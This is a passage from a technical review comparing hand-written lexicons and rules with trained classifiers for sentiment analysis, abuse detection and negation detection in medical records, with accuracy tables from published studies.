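2. Collect the operations that have climbed from the words directly below, and take one off the number of levels they still have to climb.
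3. Apply the operations that have no levels left, highest priority first, and pass the others upwards.
4. Add the totals of the branches directly below to the word's own score.

The total at the top is the score of the sentence.

### A worked sentence

Vilares and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on "He is not very handsome, but he has something that I really like". SO-CAL's lexicon gives "handsome" a score of 4 and "like" a score of 1, so plain addition gives 5. "Is" is at the top of the tree, with "not", "handsome" and "but" attached to it. "Very" is attached to "handsome", and "really" to "like". The words left out of this table have no score and trigger nothing:

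| Word visited | What the program does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| not | Sends a shift of 4 up one level | 0 |
| very | Sends a weighting of 1.25 up one level | 0 |
| handsome | Applies the weighting from "very": 4 × 1.25 | 5 |
| but | Sends a weighting of 0.75 up one level | 0 |
| really | Sends a weighting of 1.15 up one level | 0 |
| like | Applies the weighting from "really": 1 × 1.15 | 1.15 |
| is | Applies "not" to the "handsome" branch: 5 − 4 = 1; then "but": 1 × 0.75 = 0.75; then adds 1.15 | 1.90 |

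The sentence scores 1.90, which is mildly positive. "Not" and "but" both reach "is", and the program applies "not" first because of their priorities. In the opposite order, the "handsome" branch would score 5 × 0.75 − 4 = −0.25, and the total would be 0.90.

How the system treats negation matters more in this sentence than the order. If "not" reversed the sign, the branch would go from 5 to −5 and then to −3.75. The total would be −2.60, and the label would change to "negative" with the same lexicon and tree.

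### What depends on a corpus and what doesn't

The formulas, the order of the visits and most of the triggers don't depend on any collection of reviews. Vilares and colleagues, none of whom knew any German, used the same operations for English, Spanish and German, changing only the parser, the lexicon and short lists of words such as "not" and "but".

Rules like these also work on new combinations of words, because SO-CAL can negate or intensify any word in its lexicon. Taboada and colleagues point out that a classifier with separate features for "good", "not good" and "very good" treats the three as unrelated, and needs enough training examples of each.

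SO-CAL's word scores, like VADER's, come from people's judgements of each word rather than from labelled reviews. Taboada and colleagues contrast this with a support vector machine trained on film reviews, in which "plot", "script", "tv" and "2" counted as signs of a bad review. Sequels and films based on television series may well get worse reviews, but those associations don't help classify reviews of television sets.

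SO-CAL's lexicon has about 5,000 entries, and its largest sources were the 400 development reviews, 100 film reviews and an older general dictionary. Only 4 of 2,400 reviews of cameras, printers and pushchairs contained no word from the lexicon, compared with 21% of a set of MySpace comments and 54% of news headlines. Taboada and colleagues think this is mainly because comments and headlines are short, though missing vocabulary must also contribute. When a text contains no words from the lexicon, SO-CAL's label for it is only a guess.

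A longer lexicon can perform worse. When Taboada and colleagues added all the missing sentiment words from 50 film reviews to an earlier version of SO-CAL, its performance on those reviews fell by 4%. They suspect that rarer words more often describe the story than express an opinion of the film.

A lexicon's sources also affect how later test results should be interpreted. Vilares and colleagues used SO-CAL's lexicon unchanged and tested their system on the 400 reviews that had supplied many of the lexicon's words, and on the film corpus that had supplied others. Although their system had no training corpus, these test texts were therefore not entirely new to it. This overlap probably gave it only a small advantage, because SO-CAL itself did about as well on 400 new reviews from the same website as on the original 400.

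Even a word in the lexicon can have the wrong score for a particular subject. Thelwall notes that "scream" and "frightened" are negative in most texts but may indicate praise in a review of a horror film. He recommends that someone familiar with the subject check the lexicon against a sample of texts. SentiStrength can help by listing the words that occur most often in texts it has scored wrongly, but it needs human scores for those texts.

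Vilares and colleagues' system also depends on a parser trained on sentences that people had labelled with their correct trees. Their English parser found both the right head and the right relation for 89% of words, and their preliminary experiments suggested that anything above 75% is good enough. But they tested the system on reviews, and parsers can lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Plank's part-of-speech tagger did on tweets. A wrong tree can make the system apply "not" to the wrong part of a sentence. Vilares and colleagues planned to add a parser made for tweets.

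Finally, people choose a system's settings by testing it on real texts. Taboada and colleagues adjusted the shift of 4, the intensifier percentages and the extra weight for negative words mostly on their 400 development reviews. The extra weight raised accuracy by 10.5 points on those reviews, 7 points on new reviews from the same site, and only 0.1 points on film reviews. It corrects a positive lean that must have been much weaker in the film reviews.

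SentiStrength's developers wrote most of its rules after examining its mistakes on 2,600 MySpace comments. Most of those comments were positive, so the program originally treated emphasis without a sentiment word, as in "look here!!", as positive. Users can now change this "mood" setting to negative for gloomier subjects. SentiStrength also has a supervised mode, which raises or lowers the score of one word at a time by one point and keeps each change that improves accuracy on labelled texts. In that mode it is a trained classifier and, like others, risks fitting its training corpus too closely.

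A few settings like these can't capture nearly as much detail about a corpus as a trained classifier's thousands of weights. They can still be wrong for a new corpus, and checking them requires some labelled texts. Gamon and Aue derived their scores from unlabelled reviews, but they still needed labels to set the cut-offs between "positive", "neutral" and "negative", which they based on the proportions in 400 sentences that people had labelled.

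### Rules found in unlabelled text

A program can also propose the rules. The one in *Unsupervised Expressive Rules Provide Explainability and Assist Human Experts Grasping New Domains* (Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues, 2020) compares a new, unlabelled corpus with a background corpus, such as 50,000 sentences of news. It tags every word with its part of speech, its broader meanings in a dictionary database and any sentiment it expresses. It then looks for the tags that best distinguish the new corpus from the background, and combines them into longer patterns over several rounds, keeping only the best patterns each time.

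The program used debate transcripts to produce a rule that matches a word for a rank or position followed closely by a word about communication. The rule finds both "first let us address the question" and "our second argument is about", which have no words in common. A person can read, correct or reject such a rule, unlike an encoder's weights.

These rules depend on a corpus by design, because they describe how one collection of texts differs from another. If the new corpus is contracts and the background corpus is news, most of the rules will pick out legal jargon. Shnarch and colleagues therefore intend the rules as suggestions for an expert, who chooses the useful ones. In their tests, a program stood in for the expert and chose rules using 100 to 300 labelled sentences.

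The chosen rules found spam among text messages with an F1 of 82%, compared with 23% for calling every message spam. But on positive and negative film reviews, neither these rules nor any other method tested did better than giving every sentence the same label. A likely reason is that film reviews contain more praise and more complaint than news does, so comparing them with news finds both kinds of opinion without separating them.

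## Word lists and rules against trained classifiers in sentiment and abuse detection

Vilares and colleagues tested their rules alongside a neural network by Socher and colleagues, then one of the most accurate sentiment classifiers. The network also works its way up a parse tree, but it learned how to combine words from film-review sentences that online workers had labelled. These are the accuracies on three collections of English reviews:

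| Corpus | Neural network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews (the network's own corpus) | 85.40% | 75.07% |
| 400 long reviews of hotels, films, computers, music and other subjects | 62.00% | 73.75% |
| 2,000 long film reviews | 63.80% | 74.10% |

The network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points outside its training corpus, while the rules' accuracy changed by little more than one point. The rules were just as steady in other languages, with 75.75% accuracy on Spanish reviews and 72.75% on German ones.

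A change of subject can't explain the last row of the table, however, because the network was trained on film reviews and still misclassified more than a third of these film reviews.

### Single sentences and long reviews

The network labels one sentence at a time. Vilares and colleagues tried to run whole reviews through it, but 128 GB of server memory wasn't enough, so they had it label each sentence separately and treated the labels as votes. "Very positive" and "very negative" counted double, "neutral" counted as zero, and a tie made the review negative. The other settings they tried gave similar or worse results. The gap between 85.40% on single sentences and 63.80% on whole reviews therefore includes the effects of length and vote counting.

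Andreevskaia and Bergler (2008), in *When Specialists and Generalists Work Together*, measured the effect of length using what appear to be nearly the same texts. They trained one naive Bayes classifier on 2,002 long film reviews and another on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, then tested both on long reviews. With single words as features, the classifier trained on long reviews was 81.1% accurate and the one trained on sentences was 66.8% accurate. With word pairs, the figures were 83.7% and 71.2%. Training on sentences instead of long reviews thus lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points, even though both training sets came from film reviews.

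In a master's thesis, *Sentiment Analysis*, Rizgelytė (2026) similarly found that word-count classifiers and a small neural network transferred less well between IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews than the shared subject would suggest.

Length is a problem for rules too. Thelwall and colleagues designed SentiStrength for short messages. Vilares and colleagues switched on its setting for long reviews, but it was still only 56.90% accurate on the long film reviews, seven points below the neural network. The rules in the table above use the lexicon from SO-CAL, whose makers had worked mostly with long reviews.

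The rules themselves also helped much more on long texts. On single sentences, adding up the lexicon's scores without any rules gave 73.75% accuracy, and the rules raised this by only 1.3 points. On the two collections of long reviews, adding up the scores gave 65.00% and 67.77%, and the rules added 8.8 and 6.3 points, with most of the gain coming from negation. This may be because adding up scores has a positive bias that builds up over a long review, while the negation rule lowers the score of negated praise.

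### The same network on short texts

*SentiBench* (2015) avoids the problem of length by comparing 24 ready-made sentiment programs, including SO-CAL and Socher and colleagues' network, on 18 corpora of mostly short texts. The programs skip texts in which they find no sentiment, and the paper's scores for positive against negative texts cover only the texts that a program labelled. SO-CAL skipped a third of one collection of tweets, and the network skipped a ninth. To allow a fair comparison, the accuracies below count half of the skipped texts as correct, as if the program had guessed at random. The last two columns leave skipped texts out.

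| Corpus | Positive and negative texts | SO-CAL accuracy | Network accuracy | Positive texts the network got right | Negative texts the network got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 2,897 and 1,299 | 75.4% | 59.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Tweets on chosen subjects | 182 and 177 | 78.8% | 64.9% | 36.3% | 95.2% |
| Comments on Digg, a news-sharing site | 210 and 572 | 69.1% | 65.1% | 20.3% | 86.7% |
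| Comments on the BBC's forums | 99 and 653 | 70.9% | 86.3% | 40.9% | 96.5% |

The network is heavily biased towards "negative". This lowers its accuracy most on the random tweets, which are mostly positive, and hardly at all on the BBC comments, where labelling every comment negative would be 86.8% accurate. SO-CAL's errors are more evenly divided between the two labels. Some of the network's loss of accuracy therefore comes from a badly placed threshold, which a few labelled texts could correct. *SentiBench* doesn't report AUC, so it's hard to say how much.

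A bias like this could also explain the network's low scores on long reviews, because counting each sentence's label as a vote magnifies it. Suppose the network labels 45% of positive sentences correctly, as it did with the random tweets, and labels the rest negative. If the errors are independent, a favourable review of 25 positive sentences would get a positive majority only 31% of the time. If nearly all the unfavourable reviews are labelled negative, accuracy on equal numbers of both would be about 65%, close to the 62.00% and 63.80% that Vilares and colleagues measured. These assumptions are crude, and nobody seems to have checked them. But the alternatives that Vilares and colleagues mention, a different rule for ties and no double votes, would not have corrected a consistent bias.

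The kind of text still seems to matter. *SentiBench* ranks the programs on each corpus and averages the ranks. On reviews, SO-CAL came fourth and the network seventh. On tweets and other social-network posts, SO-CAL came tenth and the network 23rd out of 24. Two of the three review corpora consist of sentences about films, and the network's training sentences appear to have come from one of them. So the rules held up better than this network on unfamiliar short texts, though the gap of ten points or more on long reviews probably exaggerates their advantage.

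### A stronger opponent

The network was also a weak opponent on long reviews. Several other systems have run on the collection of long film reviews, and their results make the rules look much less impressive:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SentiStrength | 56.9% |
| Neural network trained on film sentences, with votes counted | 63.8% |
| Naive Bayes trained on film sentences | 66.8% to 71.2% |
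| Vilares and colleagues' rules | 74.1% |
| SO-CAL | 75.0% |
| Naive Bayes trained on long film reviews | 81.1% to 83.7% |

Naive Bayes trained only on film sentences came within 2.9 points of Vilares and colleagues' rules when it used word pairs. Chance could explain part of that gap, and the two tests may not have used exactly the same reviews. The version trained on long film reviews beat the rules by 7 to almost 10 points, and chance is a less likely explanation for a gap that large. But training it required about 2,000 labelled reviews, so rules remain a reasonable choice for someone without labelled data.

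### Four collections of sentences

Andreevskaia and Bergler also compared a lexicon with trained classifiers on four small collections of sentences from film reviews (1,066 sentences), newspapers (800), blogs (800) and product reviews (1,200).

A program built most of the lexicon. It started with adjectives that people had marked as positive or negative, then searched WordNet, a dictionary database, for words with related meanings or definitions. It repeated this 58 times with different starting lists. A word's score depended on how many runs labelled it positive and how many labelled it negative. Words from an older hand-labelled dictionary brought the lexicon to about 11,000 entries. A sentence's label depended on the sum of its word scores.

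The trained classifier was a support vector machine with single words as features. The middle row gives the best of the three machines trained on the other collections:

| | Films | News | Blogs | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 57.5% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 59.3% |
| Best machine trained on another collection | 55.8% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Machine trained on the same collection | 68.5% | 61.5% | 63.9% | 76.9% |

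The lexicon did better than the transferred classifiers on three of the four collections, and its accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher across all four. This comparison favors the classifiers because it uses the best training source for each collection, which nobody would know beforehand. A classifier trained on blogs scored 49.9% on news, no better than guessing.

The lexicon also did poorly, averaging 60.6% on a task where guessing gives about 50%. It matched the in-domain classifier on news and blogs only because that classifier did poorly there too. On product reviews, the lexicon was more than 17 points behind.

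The in-domain classifier probably did well on product reviews because those sentences repeat the same words often. They contain 2,832 different words, compared with 5,410 in a slightly smaller number of film sentences, so the training data had more examples of each word. More labels also help naive Bayes, which was 60.2% accurate on the 1,066 film sentences and 77.4% accurate on the full set of 10,662, while a lexicon gains nothing from extra labels.

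### Combining a lexicon with a few labels

Andreevskaia and Bergler noticed that the two kinds of system made different mistakes. They trained a classifier on 400 product-review sentences and tested it on another 400. Its positive labels were right 89.3% of the time, but its negative labels were right only 55.5% of the time. The lexicon was more accurate on negative labels (81.5%) than on positive ones (69.3%).

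Their combined system therefore gives each program a separate weight for each label. The weight is the program's precision for that label minus the 50% expected from guessing, scaled so that the two programs' weights add up to 100%. With the figures above, positive labels have a weight of 67% from the classifier and 33% from the lexicon. For negative labels, the weights are 15% and 85%.

| | Films | News | Blogs | Products | Average |
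|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with few labels | 53.5% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 58.9% | 54.2% |
| Lexicon | 54.5% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 60.7% |
| Combined | 62.1% | 73.3% | 70.9% | 78.0% | 71.1% |

A classifier barely better than guessing raised the lexicon's accuracy by ten points on average, because it was reliable on the sentences it labeled positive, where the lexicon was weakest.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain, though. The lexicon scored 62.3% on news in the first experiment and 67.8% in this one. Since the lexicon did not change, this 5.5-point difference must come mainly from which sentences were in the test set, and it is larger than the lexicon's average lead over the transferred classifiers. The gain from adding a lexicon to a small training set is larger than 5.5 points and appeared in all four collections, so the case for combining them is stronger than the case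 for using a lexicon alone.

### How many labels it takes

Riekert, Riekert and Klein (2021), in *Simple Baseline Machine Learning Text Classifiers for Small Datasets*, looked for the point at which labelling more texts stops being worthwhile. They trained two kinds of support vector machine on between 50 and 10,000 texts from seven corpora, including film reviews, restaurant reviews and news. Because results from a small training set can depend on which texts are drawn, they drew each set 20 times, for a total of 98,560 runs. They conclude that 300 labelled texts are enough for high accuracy and that adding more rarely helps much.

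Three hundred labelled examples are probably too few when each is a single sentence. Andreevskaia and Bergler had 800 labelled sentences each for news and blogs and reached only 61.5% and 63.9% accuracy. A long review contains many clues, so 300 reviews contain far more evidence than 300 sentences.

A lexicon doesn't have this drawback, but someone has to write one for the task. In *Short text classification with machine learning in the social sciences*, Shyrokykh, Girnyk and Dellmuth (2023) tried to find tweets about climate change among 5,750 from United Nations agencies. There was no standard lexicon, so they borrowed a list of five terms, including "climate", "globalwarming" and "climaterealists", and labelled a tweet as relevant if it contained any of them. Trained classifiers did better, particularly when the two classes were closer in size. The list can't find a tweet that discusses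 only carbon emissions or disaster risk, and a UN agency seems unlikely to write about "climaterealists". But the classifiers had learned from tweets by the same agencies, so this in-domain test doesn't show how well they would do on tweets by anyone else.

### Lexicons that do well on some corpora only

A lexicon can lose as much accuracy between corpora as a trained classifier does. Of the texts it labelled in *SentiBench*, VADER got 99.0% of the random tweets right, 84.4% of the tweets on chosen subjects, and 69.1% of the Digg comments. VADER's own developers had collected the random tweets and had people rate them. Some of the loss comes from label frequencies, because VADER leans towards "positive" and most of the Digg comments are negative. Much of the loss between the two sets of tweets must have other causes.

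When *SentiBench* added "neutral" as a third label, VADER had the best average rank of the 24 programs but did not come first on any corpus. Umigon, a set of rules for tweets, came first on five Twitter corpora but 18th on comments from the *New York Times*. The best program on each corpus had a macro-F1 between 44% and 75%. *SentiBench* recommends trying several programs on a sample of the new texts before choosing one, so users need some labelled texts even for programs that require no training.

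Programs trained on tweets also varied in performance. Sentiment140, which learned from a huge number of tweets labelled by their emoticons, had the second-best average rank on positive and negative social-network posts. That rank overstates its performance, because Sentiment140 labelled fewer than half of the posts. SASA, a naive Bayes classifier trained on tweets about the 2012 US presidential election, came 20th on the same corpora. Training on election tweets evidently prepared it poorly for tweets in general.

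Results on news are worse. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared many dictionaries (another name for lexicons) with trained classifiers and human coders on Dutch economic headlines. *Enhancing Theory Informed Dictionary Approaches with Glass box Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes that paper and an earlier study of economic news as finding that dictionaries agreed with human coders barely more than they would by chance, and that more sophisticated automated methods did better. Dictionaries written for one purpose have worked well in the setting they were made for, but that is no evidence that they would work elsewhere.

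The choice of dictionary can also change a study's conclusions. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) used existing dictionaries to calculate 37 sentiment scores for a large news corpus, then tested whether each score was related to the US president's approval ratings. Whether the relationship was statistically significant depended on the dictionary. A researcher who tried all the dictionaries could therefore choose which result to report, and Chan and colleagues advise against testing one hypothesis with several dictionaries. They also advise checking whether text length affects the scores.

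Averaging several lexicons into one score may get round this, provided the researcher settles on the average beforehand. Van der Veen and Bleich (2025), in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*, average a number of widely used general lexicons and compare the result with trained classifiers and large language models on benchmark corpora from several domains. They accept that lexicons may be somewhat less accurate, but argue that they generalise better and can show degrees of sentiment, which they use to study British newspapers' coverage of Muslims before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

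Averaging several word lists should cancel some of each list's quirks, but it can't remove errors they share, such as counting "frightened" against a horror film. The results on economic news also show that it is risky to assume a lexicon is independent of domain without testing it on the texts in question.

### Word lists for abusive language

Word lists may suit abuse detection better than sentiment analysis, because many words are insulting whatever the subject. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) suggests that dictionaries may work well for abuse expressed in recognisable terms, but it warns against relying on the presence of a word alone, since people use even abusive terms in different ways. It also gives the example of forum users who turned "skype" into a code word. Most lists would miss this use, and adding the word would flag every ordinary message about a Skype call. *Confronting Abusive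 Language Online* (2020), a survey, adds that some offensive texts contain no word that is abusive by itself.

Early systems often mixed rules with training. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) describes a 1997 system by Spertus, who wrote 47 linguistic rules by hand and trained a program on labelled messages to combine them. It recognised 64% of hostile messages, or "flames", and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Where flames are rare, most of its warnings would still be wrong. In 1,000 messages with 10 flames, it would find about 6 and raise about 20 false alarms. Razavi and colleagues later weighted each entry in a dictionary of insults by how abusive it was, and reported 96% accuracy on 1,525 messages from Usenet newsgroups and a company's staff conversations. Nearly a third of those messages were flames, a far higher share than in most places where the system might be used.

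*Confronting Abusive Language Online* reports that Wiegand and colleagues built a large lexicon of abusive words in 2018 and showed that it effectively detected abusive posts in domains other than the one they had used for training.

Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, compared three methods on the related task of marking the words that make a text toxic: existing lexicons, fine-tuned language models, and rationale extraction, which looks for the words that most influenced a classifier's decision about the whole text. The language models did best on texts from their training domain. The lexicons did best on texts from other domains, where the language models missed more of the explicitly toxic words than the lexicons did and also produced certain kinds of false alarm. Rationale extraction tended to miss toxic words.

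This result is better for lexicons than most of the sentiment results, but the task favours them. Finding toxic words is close to looking them up in a list, whereas deciding whether a whole message is abusive also requires judging how the writer meant the words. A lexicon could therefore beat a trained classifier at finding toxic words but do worse at identifying abusive messages, for example by flagging a message in which someone quotes an insult to complain about it.

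How researchers collect abuse corpora can also distort a lexicon's score. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* points out that abuse is rare in random samples, so researchers mostly search for it with lists of known abusive words. If the search list resembles the lexicon being tested, nearly every abusive text in the corpus will contain a word from the lexicon, and the lexicon's recall will look higher than it would on ordinary messages. Its precision may look lower, because the harmless texts in the corpus also contain those words.

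## Negation in medical records: hand-written rules that also lose accuracy

Doctors record what a patient doesn't have as well as what they do have. A search for patients with wheezing should leave out a note that contains "no wheezing", so a program that extracts information from medical records has to label each medical term "negated" or "not negated". F1 in this section is for "negated" unless stated otherwise.

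Weng, Liu and Chen (2023) collected 6,000 radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group for *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*. In 39% of the appearances of important keywords such as "fracture" or "tumor", the radiologist was denying the finding or adding a routine disclaimer. A system that alerted doctors to every keyword would therefore raise many false alarms.

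The task looks ideal for hand-written rules. About 95% of the ordinary negated statements in those reports began with "no", "without", "not" or "none", and these words keep their meaning from one hospital to the next, unlike "small", which means different things in reviews of cameras and cars.

### How NegEx works

NegEx, which Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, is the best-known set of rules for this task. Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014), in *ContextD*, describe its successor, ConText, which works in much the same way. It has four lists of phrases:

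- **Pre-triggers** deny a term that comes after them, as in "no signs of viral infection".
- **Post-triggers** deny a term that comes before them, as in "viral infection is ruled out".
- **Pseudo-triggers** look like triggers but don't deny the term, such as "no change".
- **Termination triggers**, such as "but", mark the point where a denial ends.

Every medical term starts with the label "not negated". The program then goes through each sentence as follows:

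1. Find all the phrases that are on any of the lists.
2. Ignore the pseudo-triggers, including any trigger words inside them.
3. Work out the scope of each remaining trigger, which is the stretch of text it applies to. The scope of a pre-trigger runs to the end of the sentence, and that of a post-trigger runs back to the beginning. A termination trigger cuts either of them short.
4. Change the label of every medical term within a scope to "negated".

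The original NegEx limited the scope of a negation to a certain number of words, as Sykes, Grivas and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparison of Rule-based and Neural Network Models for Negation Detection*.

ConText correctly labels "infection" as negated and "pneumonia" as not negated in the sentence "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists" (van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023, *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*), because the scope of "no signs of" starts at "infection" and stops at "but".

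Weng, Liu and Chen give "No improvement of the tumor" as an example of a NegEx error. "No" is a pre-trigger and nothing ends its scope before "tumor", so NegEx marks the tumour as absent when the patient has one that isn't getting better. Adding "no improvement" to the pseudo-triggers would correct this error, but somebody would have to notice it first.

### Four medical corpora

By 2014 many researchers considered negation in medical records a solved problem, because one system after another had scored well on its developers' own texts. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation’s Not Solved*, tested this belief on four corpora:

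| Corpus | Texts | Negated terms in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Radiology reports and breast cancer notes | 48 (4.2% of terms) |
| i2b2 | Discharge summaries and progress notes from three medical organisations | 3,609 (19.5%) |
| MiPACQ | Encyclopedia articles, doctors' questions and clinical notes | 158 (9.2%) |
| NegEx test set | Sentences from 120 reports of six kinds, all from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | 491 (20.7%) |

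They ran an unmodified version of NegEx on all four and compared it with a support vector machine, whose features included the words within three, five or ten places of the term and the exact positions of those words. Other features came from parse trees, which can connect "no" to "wheezing" in "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing" even though five words separate them.

The trained classifier also used hand-written knowledge. One feature was the nearest phrase from an expert's list of negating words, and others came from 12 rules that an earlier rule-based system applied to parse trees. Training set the weight of each of these features.

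These are the F1 scores:

| System | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified rules | 62.3% | 82.1% | 71.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier trained on SHARP | | 80.7% | 61.2% | 87.3% |
| Classifier trained on i2b2 | 74.7% | | 71.9% | 95.4% |
| Classifier trained on MiPACQ | 72.9% | 82.6% | | 59.3% |
| Classifier trained on the NegEx test set | 58.6% | 81.1% | 70.6% | |
| Classifier trained on the three other corpora | 79.0% | 83.9% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
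| Classifier trained on the same corpus | 93.5% | 93.6% | 73.6% | |

The rules scored between 13 and 33 points lower on the other three corpora than on the NegEx test set. On SHARP and i2b2, they did significantly worse than the classifier trained on the three other corpora, and much worse than the in-domain classifier. On MiPACQ, all three systems scored within five points of each other. Even the in-domain classifier reached only 73.6% there, so most of the rules' errors on MiPACQ don't come from the rules having been written for different text.

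The exact size of the drop on SHARP is uncertain. With only 48 negated terms, each one missed lowers recall by about two points, and the low share of negated terms also reduces F1.

The 95.3% is close to an in-domain score for the rules. The test reports were new, but they came from the same medical centre in Pittsburgh as the discharge summaries on which Chapman and colleagues first tested NegEx, so the ways of writing were familiar. The developers of the updated version had also worked on another 120 reports with a similar mix of types.

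That may not be the whole explanation, because the classifier trained on i2b2 scored 95.4% on the same sentences. Some i2b2 texts also come from Pittsburgh, which may have helped. But the classifier trained on MiPACQ scored only 59.3%, so the sentences weren't easy for every classifier.

### "Afebrile" and other differences in the guidelines

"Afebrile" means "without fever". It counts as negated under the i2b2 guidelines, which are based on what the doctor meant, but not in the other three corpora, which require a separate negating word such as "no".

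"Afebrile" accounts for 124 of the 3,609 negated i2b2 terms. Similar terms, such as "NAD" for "no acute distress", bring the total to 299, or 8.3%. A program that always needs a separate trigger misses all of these, so its recall on i2b2 can't exceed 91.7%, however good its lists are. A classifier trained on i2b2 can learn that "afebrile" is negated, but labeling it that way in SHARP would count as an error.

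The guidelines also differ on what counts as a medical term. The i2b2 corpus and the NegEx test set include only problems such as diseases and symptoms, while SHARP and MiPACQ also include drugs, procedures and body parts. Wu and colleagues found that neither the length nor the type of the terms fully explained the differences in scores. SHARP and MiPACQ have fairly similar guidelines, yet the classifier trained on SHARP scored lowest of any system on MiPACQ.

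The labellers in each project agreed closely, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain much of the loss. But no text was labelled under two sets of guidelines, so Wu and colleagues couldn't measure how much of the loss came from differences in the guidelines and how much from differences in the writing.

### Why more outside texts stopped helping

Wu and colleagues also trained the classifier on different shares of the i2b2 training texts, from 10% to 100%. F1 on i2b2 was still rising slightly at 100%, but on SHARP and MiPACQ it levelled off at about 20%, or roughly 2,400 medical terms.

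In all four corpora, the features that best predicted negation were variants of "no" shortly before the term or connected to it in the parse tree. A classifier can probably learn this pattern from a few examples and apply it to any of the corpora. Further examples probably teach it mostly rarer phrases, which differ more between corpora. "Denies", as in "patient denies nausea", ranked 13th among the features in the four corpora combined but 1,195th in SHARP, because radiologists rarely report what a patient told them.

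Combining corpora didn't reliably help either. On the NegEx test set, the classifier trained on i2b2 alone scored 25 points higher than the one trained on all three other corpora. Mansour and colleagues got much better results by combining review corpora, but nearly all of those corpora came from one website with one rating scale.

Wu and colleagues then tried a method called frustratingly easy domain adaptation, which makes one general copy of every feature and one copy for each corpus. The weights for a term from a given corpus are the sum of two sets:

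score = (w_general + w_corpus) · x + b

"Denies" can then have a high general weight and a correction for SHARP. The method needs labelled texts from the target corpus to learn the corrections.

| Training texts | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus only | 93.5% | 93.6% | 73.6% |
| All four corpora | 89.7% | 92.6% | 75.3% |
| All four, with domain adaptation | 97.9% | 93.9% | 73.9% |

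On i2b2, adding the other three corpora significantly lowered F1, and domain adaptation reversed the loss. None of the other differences in the table is statistically significant, including the eight-point gain on SHARP. Someone with labelled target texts would have done about as well by training on those alone.

Adapting older classifiers without target labels has also been disappointing. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*, Miller, Bethard and colleagues (2017) tried several methods that use only unlabelled target texts. The gains were modest, and the classifiers still scored well below their in-domain results.

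Pretrained encoders may need such methods less. Lin, Bethard and colleagues studied this on four medical corpora in *Does BERT need domain adaptation for clinical negation detection?* (2020). According to van Es and colleagues, the results showed that BERT performs well on negation without domain adaptation. But pretraining doesn't guarantee good transfer. Weng, Liu and Chen cite another experiment by Miller and colleagues in which RoBERTa had an F1 of 95% in-domain and 58.3% on a different corpus.

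### Dutch records

Afzal and colleagues adapted ConText to Dutch. They translated the trigger lists and then revised the rules using half of a corpus of notes by general practitioners (GPs), specialists' letters, radiology reports and discharge letters. GPs often write "fever-" to mean "no fever", so the team added a rule for the minus sign. They also limited each trigger's scope in GP notes to six words and let commas end it, because many of these notes have little grammatical structure. On the other half of the corpus, F1 was between 87% and 93% for all four types of text.

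Van Es and colleagues later ran the translated rules on the same corpus without most of those revisions. They compared the rules with two neural networks trained on the corpus: a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the words in sequence both forwards and backwards, and RobBERT, a Dutch-language encoder.

| Texts | Rules | LSTM | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP notes | 73.2% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Specialists' letters | 82.3% | 87.6% | 91.1% |
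| Radiology reports | 93.2% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Discharge letters | 90.6% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| All | 85.7% | 91.3% | 94.4% |

This comparison shows how much worse the rules do when they aren't fitted to the corpus. On GP notes, the unrevised rules scored at least 13 points lower than Afzal and colleagues' revised version. Much of that gap probably comes from the missing revisions, though some may come from using different parts of the corpus. The comparison doesn't test whether the networks transfer, because they had trained on texts from the same corpus.

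The rules wrongly labelled 331 terms "negated", and 41% of these errors came from a scope that was too long. Adding the Dutch word "wel" (roughly "but") as a termination trigger would have prevented 18 of them. In another 36%, the negation trigger applied to a neighbouring word rather than the term, as in "no further investigation of weight loss".

The rules also missed 189 negated terms. Most of these involved either the minus sign or a phrase that wasn't on the lists, such as "argues against". RobBERT made fewer errors of both kinds, wrongly marking 85 terms as negated and missing 109, but it also made errors with the minus sign.

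Correcting a rule can cause new errors. If a minus sign always negates the word before it, the program will mark infection as absent when it reads "infection-induced disease". Applying each negation to fewer words prevents some false negations, but the program then fails to negate the last items in a long list of symptoms that the patient doesn't have.

### Scottish brain scans and Taiwanese radiology reports

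Sykes and colleagues provide the best evidence for rules. They used texts from the Edinburgh Stroke Study to write a rule-based system for brain scan reports and to train two neural networks. They then tested these three systems and two existing rule-based systems on further reports from the study and on routine reports from Tayside, another Scottish region.

The new rules had the highest F1, and their lead was clearest on the Tayside reports, which nobody had used to develop them. The networks came second on both test sets, and the existing rule-based systems did worst. Adding some labelled Tayside reports to the training set narrowed the gap between the networks and the new rules.

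The two corpora were similar, however, since both contain reports of brain scans that the same kinds of experts labelled for the same diseases. Sykes and colleagues also simplified the task by counting uncertain findings as negated. Their result shows that rules written for one kind of report can work very well on similar reports from elsewhere, but the existing systems' low scores show that not every set of rules does.

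Weng, Liu and Chen used reports that differed more from the text the existing systems were built for. They tested NegEx, NegBio (which applies its rules to a parse tree) and NegBERT (an encoder trained on a corpus of reviews). They then edited the rules of the first two and retrained NegBERT on the hospitals' own labelled reports.

| System | F1 before adaptation | F1 after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
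| NegEx | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| NegBio | 58.7% | 82.6% |
| NegBERT | 39.3% | 98.1% |

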